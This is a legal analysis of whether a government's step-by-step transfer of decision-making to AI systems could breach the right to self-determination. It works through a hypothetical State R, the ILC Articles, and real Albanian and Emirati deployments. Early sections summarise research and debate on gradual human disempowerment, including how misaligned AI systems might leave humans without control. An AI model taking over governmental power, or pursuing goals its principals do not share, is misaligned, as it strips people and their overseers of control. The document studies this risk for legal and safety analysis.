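# Can a series of lawful transfers of control to AI add up to a breach of international law? Composite and continuing wrongful acts

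## The legal question and the rules it draws on

State responsibility is the branch of international law that determines when a state has broken an obligation and what it then owes. Lawyers usually apply it to single acts, such as seizing property or shelling an embassy. Special rules cover wrongs that continue over time, such as holding a prisoner unlawfully for years, and wrongs made up of many separate measures, such as a system of racial discrimination. It is an open question whether these rules also apply to a government that hands its decision-making powers to artificial intelligence (AI) systems step by step, until its people no longer control how the country is run.

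Suppose a country, State R, makes six transfers of power to AI systems over some years. Each is an "AI delegation", meaning that an AI system receives decision-making power that officials, legislators or judges previously held. Each complies with State R's own law, and no rule of international law forbids any of the six taken alone. After the sixth transfer, ministers still sign papers and parliament still meets, but neither can in practice overrule the systems. A lawyer who tests each transfer separately will find no breach, so any breach would have to come from the series as a whole.

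### How control could slip away without a decisive step

The factual side of the claim comes from research on AI risk. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Position* (2025) that small, successive improvements in AI could make people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. They call this gradual disempowerment, which is also the title of a longer paper they published that year. In their scenario, this can happen without a sudden takeover or an AI system that seeks power.

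The argument starts from why institutions serve people today. People control them explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have implicit control, which is easier to overlook, because governments need them to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight. This gives governments a reason to keep people reasonably healthy and content. Once machines can do most of this better or more cheaply, that reason disappears. Elections may continue, but voters then have to influence a state that depends on them for very little else.

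Each step has a good local justification, so no single one looks decisive. An office that adopts a better system decides faster than one that does not, and rival offices, firms and states feel pressure to follow. At each step the state depends on people a little less, and nobody measures the change. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes posted online in 2025, quotes the longer paper on how this might go in government. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, then how to write them, then what the law is, and in the end humans hold sovereignty only in name while AI systems carry out much of the law. In a 2026 paper that *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* summarises, Subramanyam Sahoo proposed that such steps are linked because human slowness leads to deeper delegation, delegation lets human skill wither, and people without the skill find it increasingly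 hard to resist. This link would interest a lawyer because it suggests that earlier transfers help cause later ones.

The critical notes also raise a serious objection. They accept that a state which no longer needs its citizens' labour may neglect them, but expect power to pass to a small group of officials, executives and owners of capital. For humans to lose control entirely, the AI systems would also have to be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their human principals do not share. Without misalignment, the few dozen people at the top would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and strong selfish reasons to listen. The notes roughly guess that a world where all humans lose power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

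Kulveit answered in the discussion under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Much in the United Kingdom still happens in the King's name, and the tax authority descends from medieval customs collectors over whom the monarch once had a great deal of say. He expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution rather than its nominal head, which would leave humans to rubber-stamp decisions. David Duvenaud, a co-author, made a similar argument in an August 2025 interview with Wilbin, saying that people could lose control over the future even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals. Another participant in the discussion objected that English kings lost their powers through civil war and revolution rather than gradual change, and the notes' author asked why officeholders would not see the change coming and adjust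 the systems' goals.

I would put little weight on the monarchy example in either direction, and the legal claim does not need it.

If a small elite keeps power, the people have still lost control of their government, and the case starts to resemble older complaints about rulers who govern without the people's participation. A case in which nobody keeps power is new. The dispute over who keeps power matters more for proof, since a court would want evidence of who can actually overrule the AI systems.

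Two further criticisms bear on proof. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out resistance, such as that of English textile workers in 1811–1812 and of the Hollywood writers who struck over AI in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge, where Kulveit and his co-authors foresee a global and permanent loss. That is a fair criticism of a forecast for humanity, but a claim against State R concerns one country, and a lawsuit would itself be a form of resistance. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises a harder point for a claimant, which is that the disempowerment argument assumes institutions serve people well enough today that people have something to lose. Anyone who brings the claim therefore has to show how much control State R's people had before the first transfer.

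### What makes an act internationally wrongful

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which lawyers call the ILC Articles, is the closest thing to a code on the subject. The Commission is a body of legal experts that the United Nations General Assembly created to codify and develop international law. In December 2001 the Assembly annexed the Articles to a resolution and commended them to governments, but it left open whether they should become a treaty, and they have not become one.

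The Articles draw their authority from custom, the unwritten law formed by practices that states follow and accept as binding. In its 2024 position, reproduced in CCDCOE's *State responsibility* on a reference site about cyber law, the African Union refers to the customary rules on state responsibility "as reflected in" the Articles. Many governments and courts treat the Articles in much the same way. Not every article is necessarily custom, however, so a state that relies on Article 15 may have to show that this article in particular states the law.

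Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The article does not mention intention or damage, which matter only where the obligation itself requires them. There is therefore no general requirement for a claimant to show that anyone in State R planned the outcome.

A transfer can be lawful under domestic law, international law, or both. State R may argue that its parliament approved each transfer under the constitution. That defence fails under Article 3, because international law alone determines whether an act is internationally wrongful. State R's better defence is that each transfer also complied with international law. A claimant cannot respond by conceding that State R did nothing wrong and still holding it responsible for the bad result, because, according to the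 International Law Commission's commentary, responsibility under the Articles results exclusively from a wrongful act. The commentary also confines the Articles to states, so the responsibility of the companies that build the AI systems is left to other rules.

Lawyers divide the rules in this field into primary and secondary rules. Primary rules set out what a state must or must not do, such as the rule against torture. Secondary rules determine when a breach has occurred and what follows from it. The textbook chapter *State responsibility* explains that the secondary rules apply when a state breaches any primary obligation, even one with its own remedies, although a system designed for a particular obligation generally prevails if it conflicts with them.

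The claim centres on two secondary rules, Articles 14 and 15. Article 14 determines when a breach occurs and how long it lasts, and it distinguishes an act that continues from a finished act whose effects continue. Article 15 determines when a breach consisting of a series of actions or omissions occurs and how long it lasts.

Neither article can create a prohibition that doesn't already exist. If no primary rule forbids a government to give away the substance of public power, six transfers are no more a breach than one. This is the source of much of the difficulty in the case against State R. It is easy to miss because the phrase "composite act" suggests that adding up the transfers is enough to establish a breach.

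### Peremptory norms

States can agree between themselves to depart from most rules of international law, but not from a peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines such a norm as one that the international community of states as a whole accepts and recognises as allowing no derogation, and that only a later norm of the same character can modify. A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when it is concluded. The prohibition of genocide is a standard example of a peremptory norm. The claim against State R relies chiefly on the right of peoples to self-determination, which the Commission also counts among these norms.

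Peremptory status matters to the claim in two ways. First, the Articles recognise several circumstances that take away the wrongfulness of an act, but Article 26 rules them all out where the obligation arises under a peremptory norm. State R would be most tempted to plead necessity. It might argue that rival states had handed their administration to faster systems and that it had to follow or collapse. Even without Article 26, this plea would have to meet the strict conditions of Article 25: the act must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and the state must not have contributed to the situation.

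The other effect is on third states. Under Article 40, a breach of a peremptory norm is serious if it involves a gross or systematic failure to fulfil the obligation. Other states must then cooperate to end the breach by lawful means, and they may not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help maintain it.

### What the claim has to show

A lawyer bringing the claim against State R would have to answer six questions in order, because if the claim fails on the second, the later ones do not arise.

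1. Which acts belong to the series, and are they all acts of the state?
2. Which international obligation do they breach together, if none of them breaches it alone?
3. Is the breach composite, continuing, or both?
4. From what date does it run?
5. Is it serious enough to count as a gross or systematic failure under a peremptory norm?
6. Who may bring the claim, and before what court or other body?

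Existing work addresses parts of this question. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, examines how a state can incur responsibility when military AI is involved in a violation, and remarks that state responsibility remains a relatively underexplored angle on AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives an international obligation to regulate AI from the right to life in human rights treaties and custom. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) invokes *jus cogens* for protection against genocide, and argues that states must protect humans from being killed by AI. The last two works concern survival, so they do not cover a population that is safe and well fed but has no say in its government.

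The closest existing work is by Henning Lahmann, a legal scholar at Leiden University. Lahmann treats self-determination as a procedural right to political action, which he takes to be spontaneous by nature, drawing on Rosa Luxemburg and Hannah Arendt. He examines the conflict between this right and the algorithmic systems of military and security forces, with the Palestinian people as his case. He is concerned with systems that these forces use on a people, whereas State R's government hands over its own functions to AI at home.

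No published work appears to apply Article 15 to AI delegation, though general searches may have missed one in a law journal. The claim against State R is therefore a reconstruction. It combines the Commission's rules on breach with the account of gradual loss by Kulveit and his co-authors, and no known judgment or publication does the same.

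## Listing the transfers of control and attributing them to the state

The claim against State R starts with a list of its transfers of power to AI systems. For each transfer, the claimant has to prove that power moved in practice as well as on paper, and that the transfer counts as the state's own conduct, which lawyers call attribution.

### What the record has to show

The claimant needs five facts about each transfer:

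- which power moved;
- which legal act moved it, such as a statute, a decree, a contract or an internal instruction;
- who can overrule the system;
- how often they do so;
- what taking the power back would require.

Each power should be described narrowly. "The ministry uses AI in welfare" could cover anything from a spelling checker to a system that stops people's payments, whereas "the system decides housing benefit claims" identifies for a judge what officials no longer decide. The legal act shows who authorised the change and when, but practice may differ from it. A statute may give an AI system a purely advisory role while officials sign every recommendation because they lack the time or expertise to check it. Governments also sometimes announce that an AI system will make decisions when it makes none in practice.

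Figures on how often officials overrule a system are useful only alongside an estimate of how often the system is wrong. Suppose officials change 0.5% of its decisions. That could mean the system rarely makes mistakes or that nobody is checking. If independent reviewers find mistakes in 6% of the system's decisions, the officials are catching fewer than one mistake in ten, and their power to overrule the system is mostly nominal.

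State R would hold most of this evidence. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), a case about mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) allowed more use of inference and circumstantial evidence where one state had exclusive control of the territory. A claimant could argue by analogy that staffing figures, appeal statistics and procurement notices should be enough if State R refuses to release its logs.

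To take a power back, the state needs a vote, people who can do the work, usable data and the right to end any contract with the supplier. If human skill declines after delegation, as Sahoo proposed, reversal becomes harder every year, even if the law stays the same.

### What governments had handed over by late 2026

In the best-known example, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the AI system Diella in September 2025 as a virtual minister in charge of public procurement, the state's purchases from private suppliers. Diella had started earlier that year on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helped people and businesses obtain official documents. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and the government gave no details of how humans would oversee it.

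Rama has also described a smaller role for Diella. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella and wanted it to process data quickly. The article also reports that anti-corruption prosecutors placed the head of the agency that runs the state's digital infrastructure and her deputy under house arrest, in a case that includes allegations of rigged tenders. It calls the two officials Diella's designers. The allegations are not evidence about Diella itself, but they are a reason to record who configures a system as well as who may overrule it.

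*Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026), published by the public broadcaster RTSH on 17 November 2026, reported that a second system, Gjoni, would soon join Diella. Rama announced it while presenting a new model of centralised procurement. According to the Media and Information Agency's official account, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology will support every stage of the process while humans continue to make the decisions. Diella is to supervise technical specifications, price ceilings and bid evaluation, but Rama said the government was only now ready to start building the new electronic system. He added that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process manually (Albeu, *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*).

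Even the start date is unclear. The headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), apparently from October, gives the start of AI use in procurement as "within autumn", while the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives the economy minister's target as autumn of the following year. Rama's speech in November makes the later date more plausible. None of these accounts reports that Diella has awarded a contract, or cites a law that allows it to. Rama mentioned a new procurement bill, but described its purpose as completing Albania's alignment with European Union rules. On this evidence, a claimant could prove an announcement and a planned role in preparing and evaluating tenders, but not a transfer of the power to award them.

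The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has more systems in use, at higher levels of government. Its best-known plan concerns lawmaking. In April 2025 the Cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to connect all federal and local laws with court rulings, executive procedures and public services, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet*. The lawmaking system was still under development in November 2026. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports a speech in which Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, said the government hoped to make it available the following year. The system is meant to shorten the process of issuing legislation by up to 70%, find gaps in the law and propose drafts for specialists to review.

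The Cabinet itself already uses AI. On 2 September 2026 the prime minister announced the start of the "Cabinet AI Advisor", a set of 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026). The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* adds that they present recommendations drawn from an approved set of sources. The government of Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates, has a similar system that analyses proposals and writes summaries, while the crown prince approves the decisions, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026).

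In September the UAE Cabinet also approved a system to issue its decisions "supported by agentic AI technologies", meaning AI that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The phrase could mean that software drafts and circulates decisions for ministers to approve, or that it is allowed to issue some itself. Public announcements don't make clear which is meant, so a claimant would need the text of the approval.

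The government's wording on public services has become more cautious. In April 2026 it promised to move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI "capable of autonomous decision-making and execution", in the words of Sharjah 24's *UAE to deploy Agentic AI across 50% of government within 2 years* (2026). The strategy the Cabinet approved in November keeps the 50% target but refers to models "supported by" such AI, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The National's *UAE unveils AI and data authority to create 'faster and smarter' government* (2026) reports that a first wave of AI agents arrived in May, for tax auditing, procurement and other tasks. Al Hammadi gave the example of an AI agent that processes and issues a trade licence, and said applicants must be able to find out who is responsible and challenge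 a wrong or biased decision. None of these sources reports how often officials overrule the agents, which is the figure that would matter most in court.

### State R's six transfers

State R and its transfers are invented. None of the governments described above has made such a series.

| Year | Transfer | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | AI decides 90% of tax and benefit claims | Anyone affected can appeal to a human |
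| 2028 | AI awards public contracts | Staff can overrule an award |
| 2029 | AI drafts all government bills | Parliament can amend or reject a bill |
| 2031 | AI sets the budget | Two thirds of parliament can object and stop it |
| 2032 | Staff able to overrule the AI fall from 4,000 to 150 | The remaining 150 can overrule it |
| 2033 | A constitutional amendment protects the earlier transfers | Four fifths of parliament can take a power back after two years' notice |

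State R joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights on 1 January 2030, between the third and fourth transfers. Article 1 of the treaty recognises the right of peoples to self-determination.

The first three transfers have partial counterparts in the Albanian and Emirati plans, but the last three go well beyond those plans. In 2032 and 2033, people lose much of their ability to change the decisions that the AI systems already make, although no new type of decision passes to the systems.

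Suppose the AI makes nine million tax and benefit decisions a year. If 4,000 staff had to check them all, each would check nine per working day. With 150 staff, each would have to check 240, which leaves two minutes per decision in an eight-hour day. The smaller staff would have the same legal power as before, but they could use it properly in only a small share of cases.

The voting rules have a similar effect. In a parliament of 300 members, a government normally needs 151 votes to pass a budget if everyone votes. From 2031 the AI's budget takes effect unless 200 members object, so 101 members can protect it by doing nothing. From 2033 taking any power back requires the support of 240 members, so 61 can block it. Even after a successful vote, the systems stay in charge for the two-year notice period.

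Two variants of the case each change one fact. In Variant B, voters approve every step by referendum. In Variant C, a company controlled by a foreign country, State S, runs the AI system.

### The decision to delegate and the system's outputs

The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) collects 154 instances, up to January 2010, in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies referred to the ILC Articles or their commentaries. All 154 predate AI systems like Diella, so a claimant has to argue from rules about people and institutions.

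Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whether the organ has legislative, executive, judicial or other functions. State R therefore acts when its parliament passes a law that hands over a power, or when a ministry carries out that law.

The staff cut of 2032 may look less like an act, because the ministries may have left posts empty as people retired. That would not affect attribution, because omissions count as well as actions.

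In Variant B, State R might argue that the voters made the decision. Its organs would still have held the referendums, enacted the results and switched on the systems, so the transfers remain its acts. Whether the voters' approval prevents a breach of the right to self-determination is a separate question that depends on what that right requires.

Attributing the AI's outputs to the state needs more argument, whether the output is a refused benefit claim or an awarded contract. The Articles refer to the conduct of persons and entities, and software usually has no legal status of its own. The simplest answer is to treat the software as the ministry's tool. When a tax authority sends a demand that its computer calculated, the demand is the authority's act, and a more capable computer does not change this. Attribution therefore doesn't depend on giving the software an official title, as Albania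 did with Diella.

State R could use the claimant's own evidence against this argument by saying that if nobody in government can control the systems, their outputs are not the government's acts. But attribution under Article 4 depends on the actor's position within the state. Control is the test only under Article 8, which covers actors outside the state's institutions.

Article 7 also supports the claimant. An organ that exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions still acts for the state if it acts in its official capacity. In the *Caire* case of 1929, a French-Mexican claims commission held Mexico responsible after Mexican officers killed a French citizen who had refused to give them money. The commission's reason was that the officers had used their position and the means that came with it. A procurement system that excludes bidders against its instructions is comparable, since it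 can exclude them only because State R gave its awards legal force.

But if hackers seized the system and issued awards themselves, their conduct would not be attributable to State R, although State R might be responsible for failing to secure the system.

Although the series consists of decisions to delegate, it would be risky for the claimant to ignore the AI's outputs, because under the fifth transfer the AI sets the budget from 2031. The staff cut of 2032 may therefore have begun as a line in a budget that no minister wrote, and State R could then argue that one of the six transfers was the system's doing. The claimant would answer that State R's law gave the budget legal force, that parliament could have objected, and that ministries carried out the cut. This answer is strong, but it requires evidence of how the cut came about.

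### Systems run by contractors

If a ministry buys software and operates it, the result is attributable to the state under Article 4, but the claimant needs another rule of attribution if a company runs the system and issues the decisions.

Article 5 applies to a person or entity that is not a state organ but that the state's law empowers to exercise elements of governmental authority. The conduct of such a person or entity is an act of the state when they act in that capacity. The Commission's commentary gives the example of private security firms contracted to act as prison guards. Deciding tax claims and awarding public contracts are governmental tasks, so Article 5 would cover a company that performs them under State R's law. It would not cover the company's sales to other customers or its treatment of employees. Article 7 applies here too, so State R would be responsible for official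 decisions in which the company exceeded its mandate.

Attribution is difficult when no law empowers the company. For example, an official may have signed a contract for "decision support", and the ministry may have gradually come to treat the company's results as final. The claimant could try Article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua* (1986) and the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), the ICJ required effective control over the operations in which the alleged violations took place, so general support for the group that carried them out was not enough. A ministry that never looks at the company's work would probably not have such control.

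Article 11, which covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own, is more promising. After militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to maintain it, and the ICJ held that this turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state. General expressions of support are not enough, but a ministry that issues a company's decisions under its own name and enforces them has adopted them in any ordinary sense of the word.

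In Variant C the company belongs to State S's sphere, but it decides State R's tax claims and awards State R's contracts. If State R's law gives the company those tasks, its decisions are acts of State R under Article 5. They may also be acts of State S. According to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), the same conduct may be attributable to several states.

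International law generally treats a company as separate from the state that owns it, so State S's control of the company is not enough to attribute the company's decisions to State S. The claimant would have to show that State S used its control to bring about particular decisions, for example by ordering the company to favour suppliers from State S. The claimant would also have to identify an obligation that State S itself broke, because each state is responsible for its own conduct under its own obligations.

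### Private firms and the failure to regulate

Much of the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit et al. describe would begin in private firms. A bank that replaces its loan officers with an AI system is not an organ of State R, exercises no governmental authority and does not follow State R's instructions. Its decision is therefore not an act of State R, even if ministers praise it. If State R subsidises the AI system, the subsidy is an act of State R, but the bank's decision to replace its staff is still not.

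State R may nevertheless be responsible for failing to regulate, if international law required it to act. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ held Albania responsible because it knew about the mines and did not warn approaching ships. The Court did not have to find that Albania had laid them. A claimant complaining about unregulated AI would likewise have to show that State R had a duty to protect people from what private firms do, knew or should have known of the danger, and could have acted.

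Human rights law contains duties of this kind, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* derives one for AI from the right to life. The ICJ's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change also treats regulating private emitters as part of a state's duty of due diligence, the care that can reasonably be expected of it. It is much less clear that self-determination obliges a state to protect its people's economic bargaining power from automation.

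A gap in regulation does not prove a wrongful omission. According to Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*, the UAE has no single comprehensive AI law, and the mandate of its new AI authority mainly concerns the federal government. It is not yet clear whether the authority will gain powers over private firms, but data protection law, cybercrime law and industry-specific rules already apply to those firms. A claimant would have to show which international duty these rules leave unfulfilled.

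The claimant against State R would do better to limit the series to the six transfers and use private automation as evidence of their effect. If firms can run without most of their workers, a general strike puts less pressure on the government, and people have one fewer way to oppose a budget that parliament can hardly stop.

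## Choosing the obligation: does self-determination limit what a government may hand to AI?

Articles 14 and 15 of the ILC Articles create no duties, so the claimant against State R has to name another rule that already forbids the end result, a state whose people no longer control their government. Most of the case depends on which rule the claimant chooses.

The claim needs a rule that binds State R, protects its people from their own government, and still applies after parliament or the voters have approved the transfers. For the strongest version of the claim, the rule must also be a peremptory norm. No rule clearly meets all these conditions. Self-determination is the natural place to start because it is the peremptory norm most directly concerned with who governs a people.

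### What the texts protect

In 1966 the UN General Assembly adopted two human rights treaties, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Under Article 1, which is the same in both, all peoples have the right of self-determination, and by virtue of it they "freely determine their political status and freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". States that join either treaty must promote and respect this right.

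According to *Self Determination in Article 1 as Claimable Right*, the only human rights treaties that proclaim the right to self-determination are the two Covenants and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. States outside these treaties have duties of self-determination mainly under custom. State R was in that position when it made its first three transfers, because it did not join the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights until 2030.

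The main evidence of the customary rule is the Friendly Relations Declaration, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in 1970. The International Court of Justice (2019) held in its Chagos Archipelago advisory opinion that the Declaration confirmed the customary status of the right to self-determination. Under the Declaration, a people may choose independence, association or integration with another state, or any other political status it freely determines. The Declaration also protects the territorial integrity of states that respect self-determination and so have a government representing the whole people "without distinction as to race, creed or colour".

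The claimant would stress that the government must represent the whole people. State R would rely on the words about race, creed and colour, because a government that shuts everyone out equally makes no such distinction. It could add that the Declaration's specific ban covers "any forcible action" that deprives a people of the right, and that none of the six transfers involved force.

The claimant's best text is the Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 12* (1984). The Committee is the expert body that monitors the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and its general comments explain how it reads the treaty. In *General Comment 12*, it said that Article 1 creates obligations for states "in relation to their own peoples" as well as towards peoples elsewhere. It asked every state party to describe the constitutional and political processes that "in practice" allow the exercise of the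 right to self-determination, and complained that many states' reports ignored Article 1 or mentioned only election laws.

Those two words matter for State R, where parliament still meets and votes. A description of its constitution would not satisfy the Committee if its people could not use the constitution to change what the government does. General comments do not bind states, but in the *Diallo* case (2010) the ICJ said it should give the Committee's interpretation great weight.

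The most detailed judicial account of the right to self-determination is in the International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* (2024), on Israel's policies in the occupied Palestinian territory. The Court examined four elements of the right: a people's territorial integrity, its integrity as a people, its sovereignty over natural resources, and its freedom to determine its political status and pursue its development. State R has not divided its territory, driven out its population or taken its people's resources for outsiders, so the claimant can rely only on the last element.

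Under that element, the Court said that Palestinian dependence on Israel for basic goods and services impaired self-determination. This is useful by analogy because State R's people also depend on systems they cannot direct. But the Court was describing dependence on an occupying power, and every modern population depends on its own state for services.

### Can a people's own government violate the right?

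Lawyers distinguish external self-determination, which concerns a people's status in relation to other states, from internal self-determination, which concerns how that people is governed at home. The claim is about internal self-determination, and the people is State R's whole population, so the claimant doesn't have to show that a minority qualifies as a people or that anyone may secede.

On the narrow view, the right to self-determination protects only peoples under colonial rule or foreign occupation, and racial groups that their government excludes from power. Antonio Cassese concluded in *Self-Determination of Peoples* (1995) that customary law goes no further. James Crawford took a similar position in *The Creation of States in International Law* (2006). He thought that for a people that already has its own state, the principle mainly bans outside intervention, including in its choice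 of government. On this view, the right protects State R's people from other states but gives them little protection against their own ministers.

Some governments have defended the narrow view. When India joined the two Covenants in 1979, it declared that the right in Article 1 applied only to peoples under foreign domination and not to independent states. France, West Germany and the Netherlands objected, and West Germany answered that the right belongs to all peoples.

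Cassese read self-determination more broadly under the Covenants than under customary international law. He thought Article 1 gives the whole population of each member state a continuing right to authentic self-government, including a real and free choice of rulers. Thomas Franck, in *The Emerging Right to Democratic Governance* (1992), went further and treated self-determination as the historical root of a right to democracy that was forming in international law.

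In 1994, army officers overthrew the Gambia's elected president, Dawda Jawara. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights later held that the coup had violated the Gambian people's right to choose their government freely, under the self-determination article of the African Charter. Gambians had committed the violation against the whole Gambian people, so the finding did not depend on colonial rule or racial exclusion. However, the decision interprets a regional treaty, and a coup is a single forcible act of the kind that State R avoided.

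The broad view seems to me the better reading of the Covenant. Article 1 refers to "all peoples", and its third paragraph mentions states with colonial responsibilities only as one group among the parties it binds. The objections to India's declaration also support this reading. The broad view is much weaker in custom, which is a difficulty for the claimant. The International Court of Justice called self-determination peremptory "in cases of foreign occupation", and Dehm, Dolan-Evans and colleagues, in *The Keys to the Door and the Tools We Inherit*, accordingly describe the opinion as giving peremptory status to aspects of the right. A different aspect best fits State R.

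Even the broad view is hard to apply to State R, which still holds elections and whose parliament can take back any power with 240 of 300 votes. If State R violates the right to self-determination, so do many one-party states and absolute monarchies. Many governments that allow no competitive elections have joined the Covenant, and other states seldom accuse them of violating Article 1. A court might well hesitate to say for the first time, in a case about software, that they violate it. The claimant can answer that silence about dictatorships doesn't show that governments think them lawful, but it would be better to rely on the narrower rule that a people may choose almost any form of government, provided that it keeps a real ability to choose again.

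### Exercising the right or giving it up

State R would reply that handing administration to AI is itself a choice of government. In *Western Sahara* (1975), the ICJ said that no rule of international law requires a state's structure to follow a particular pattern. In *Nicaragua* (1986), it defended each state's freedom to choose its political, social and economic system. Democracies also give large powers to bodies that voters don't control day to day. Independent central banks set interest rates, and members of the European Union let common institutions make binding law. On this argument, a people may give such powers to an AI system just as it may give them to a central bank or a union of states.

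The claimant's answer draws on rules for ending colonial rule. Governments disagreed about when a colonial power could stop reporting to the UN on a territory, and the UN General Assembly's *Principles which should guide Members* (1960), better known as resolution 1541, set out the conditions. A territory could reach full self-government by becoming independent, freely associating with an independent state or integrating with one. An associated territory governs itself but usually leaves some functions, such as defence, to its partner. The Cook Islands have had this relationship with New Zealand since 1965.

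Principle VII of the resolution requires free association to be the people's free and voluntary choice, "expressed through informed and democratic processes". The people must also remain free to change the territory's status later, by democratic means and through constitutional processes. Delegation to AI is a fairly close parallel, because in both cases a people leaves some functions of government to an outside body while keeping its own institutions. If Principle VII is the model, such an arrangement is an exercise of self-determination only while the people can still end it.

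State R would point to integration with another state, because Principles VIII and IX give a people no right to leave afterwards. A people can apparently give up its separate status permanently. The claimant can accept this and reply that Principle VIII requires the people of the territory to have equal citizenship and equal opportunities for "effective participation at all levels" in the executive, legislative and judicial organs of the enlarged state. They therefore gain a share in governing that state when they lose their own government. State R's people give up control without gaining such a share, because no larger electorate governs the AI systems.

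This is the claimant's most persuasive argument about reversibility, but it is still an analogy. The General Assembly wrote Resolution 1541 to settle when states must report on territories under colonial rule. A judge who takes the narrow view of self-determination has no reason to extend the resolution to State R.

A judge who does extend it must then decide whether State R's people can still change their minds. On paper they can, though the 2033 amendment requires four fifths of parliament and two years' notice. Neither condition is unusual on its own. Many constitutions entrench some rules, and a few forbid certain amendments altogether. A state that leaves the European Union normally waits up to two years after giving notice. If these conditions were enough for a violation, much ordinary constitutional law would be unlawful.

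The claimant should therefore consider the formal conditions together with the 2032 staff cut. If State R could train 500 new officials a year, it would need almost eight years to get back to 4,000, but the notice period is only two years. A parliament that voted to take back tax and benefit decisions would then have to either postpone the change or leave millions of claims undecided. Some members would vote against reversal for that reason alone, even if they disliked the systems. This evidence would support the claim more strongly than the four-fifths rule, but State R could weaken it considerably by keeping a trained reserve of officials.

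German constitutional law offers a closer comparison on the budget. In 2011 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints against German guarantees for indebted euro countries, but held that parliament may not give away its responsibility for the budget through vague authorisations, because the right to vote would then lose its substance. The Court did not object to expensive commitments if parliament itself approved them and kept control. State R's budget transfer of 2031 would be hard to reconcile with this reasoning. The ruling applies the German constitution and creates no duty for other states, but the claimant can cite it to show that judges can distinguish delegating a power from leaving an elected parliament without real power.

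The claimant could also rely on the word "inalienable". In paragraph 257 of the 2024 opinion, the International Court of Justice said that an occupying power cannot set conditions for the existence of the Palestinian people's right to self-determination, "in view of its character as an inalienable right". Calling a right inalienable can mean that nobody may take it from its holder, or that the holder may not give it away. The Court needed only the first meaning, because Israel was imposing the conditions and the Palestinians had given nothing up.

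The Human Rights Committee used the same word for all peoples, not only those under occupation, but did not say whether a people can surrender the right. The word is therefore consistent with the claim but does not prove it. If a people cannot surrender the right, its approval of one arrangement cannot prevent it from choosing another later. Approval could still make the arrangement lawful for as long as the people wants it.

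### Consent by parliament and by referendum

The Chagos opinion shows how closely judges may examine consent. Mauritius was a British colony until 1968. In September 1965, at Lancaster House in London, the Mauritian premier and other representatives agreed in principle that Britain could separate the Chagos Archipelago from the rest of the colony. They attached conditions, including the islands' eventual return.

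Britain had the agreement of local politicians, but the International Court of Justice did not accept it as the people's consent. The Court quoted a UN committee's finding that the constitution of Mauritius gave the people's representatives no real legislative or executive power, and that Britain held nearly all authority. It applied "heightened scrutiny" and concluded that the separation did not rest on the free and genuine will of the people.

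For State R, the Court's reasoning becomes more relevant with each transfer. The parliament that approved the changes of 2027, 2028 and 2029 had full power to refuse them and depended on nobody, so its consent looks free. By 2031 an AI system was drafting all government bills, presumably including the bill that gave AI the budget. By 2033 the members who voted on the constitutional amendment could stop a budget only with a two-thirds majority, and ministries had few officials left who could give members independent advice.

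But State R's parliament was much freer than the Mauritian ministers, because it could have rejected the amendment and no foreign government had authority over it. The claimant would need evidence of pressure or ignorance, such as members who asked for an independent assessment of the amendment and could not get one. The Court also confined its analysis to decolonisation and noted that custom prescribes no single mechanism for consulting a people. State R therefore had no general duty to hold a referendum.

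In Variant B the government held a referendum before every transfer, which greatly strengthens its defence. If voters understood a proposal, debated it freely and approved it, a court would struggle to call the result a denial of self-determination.

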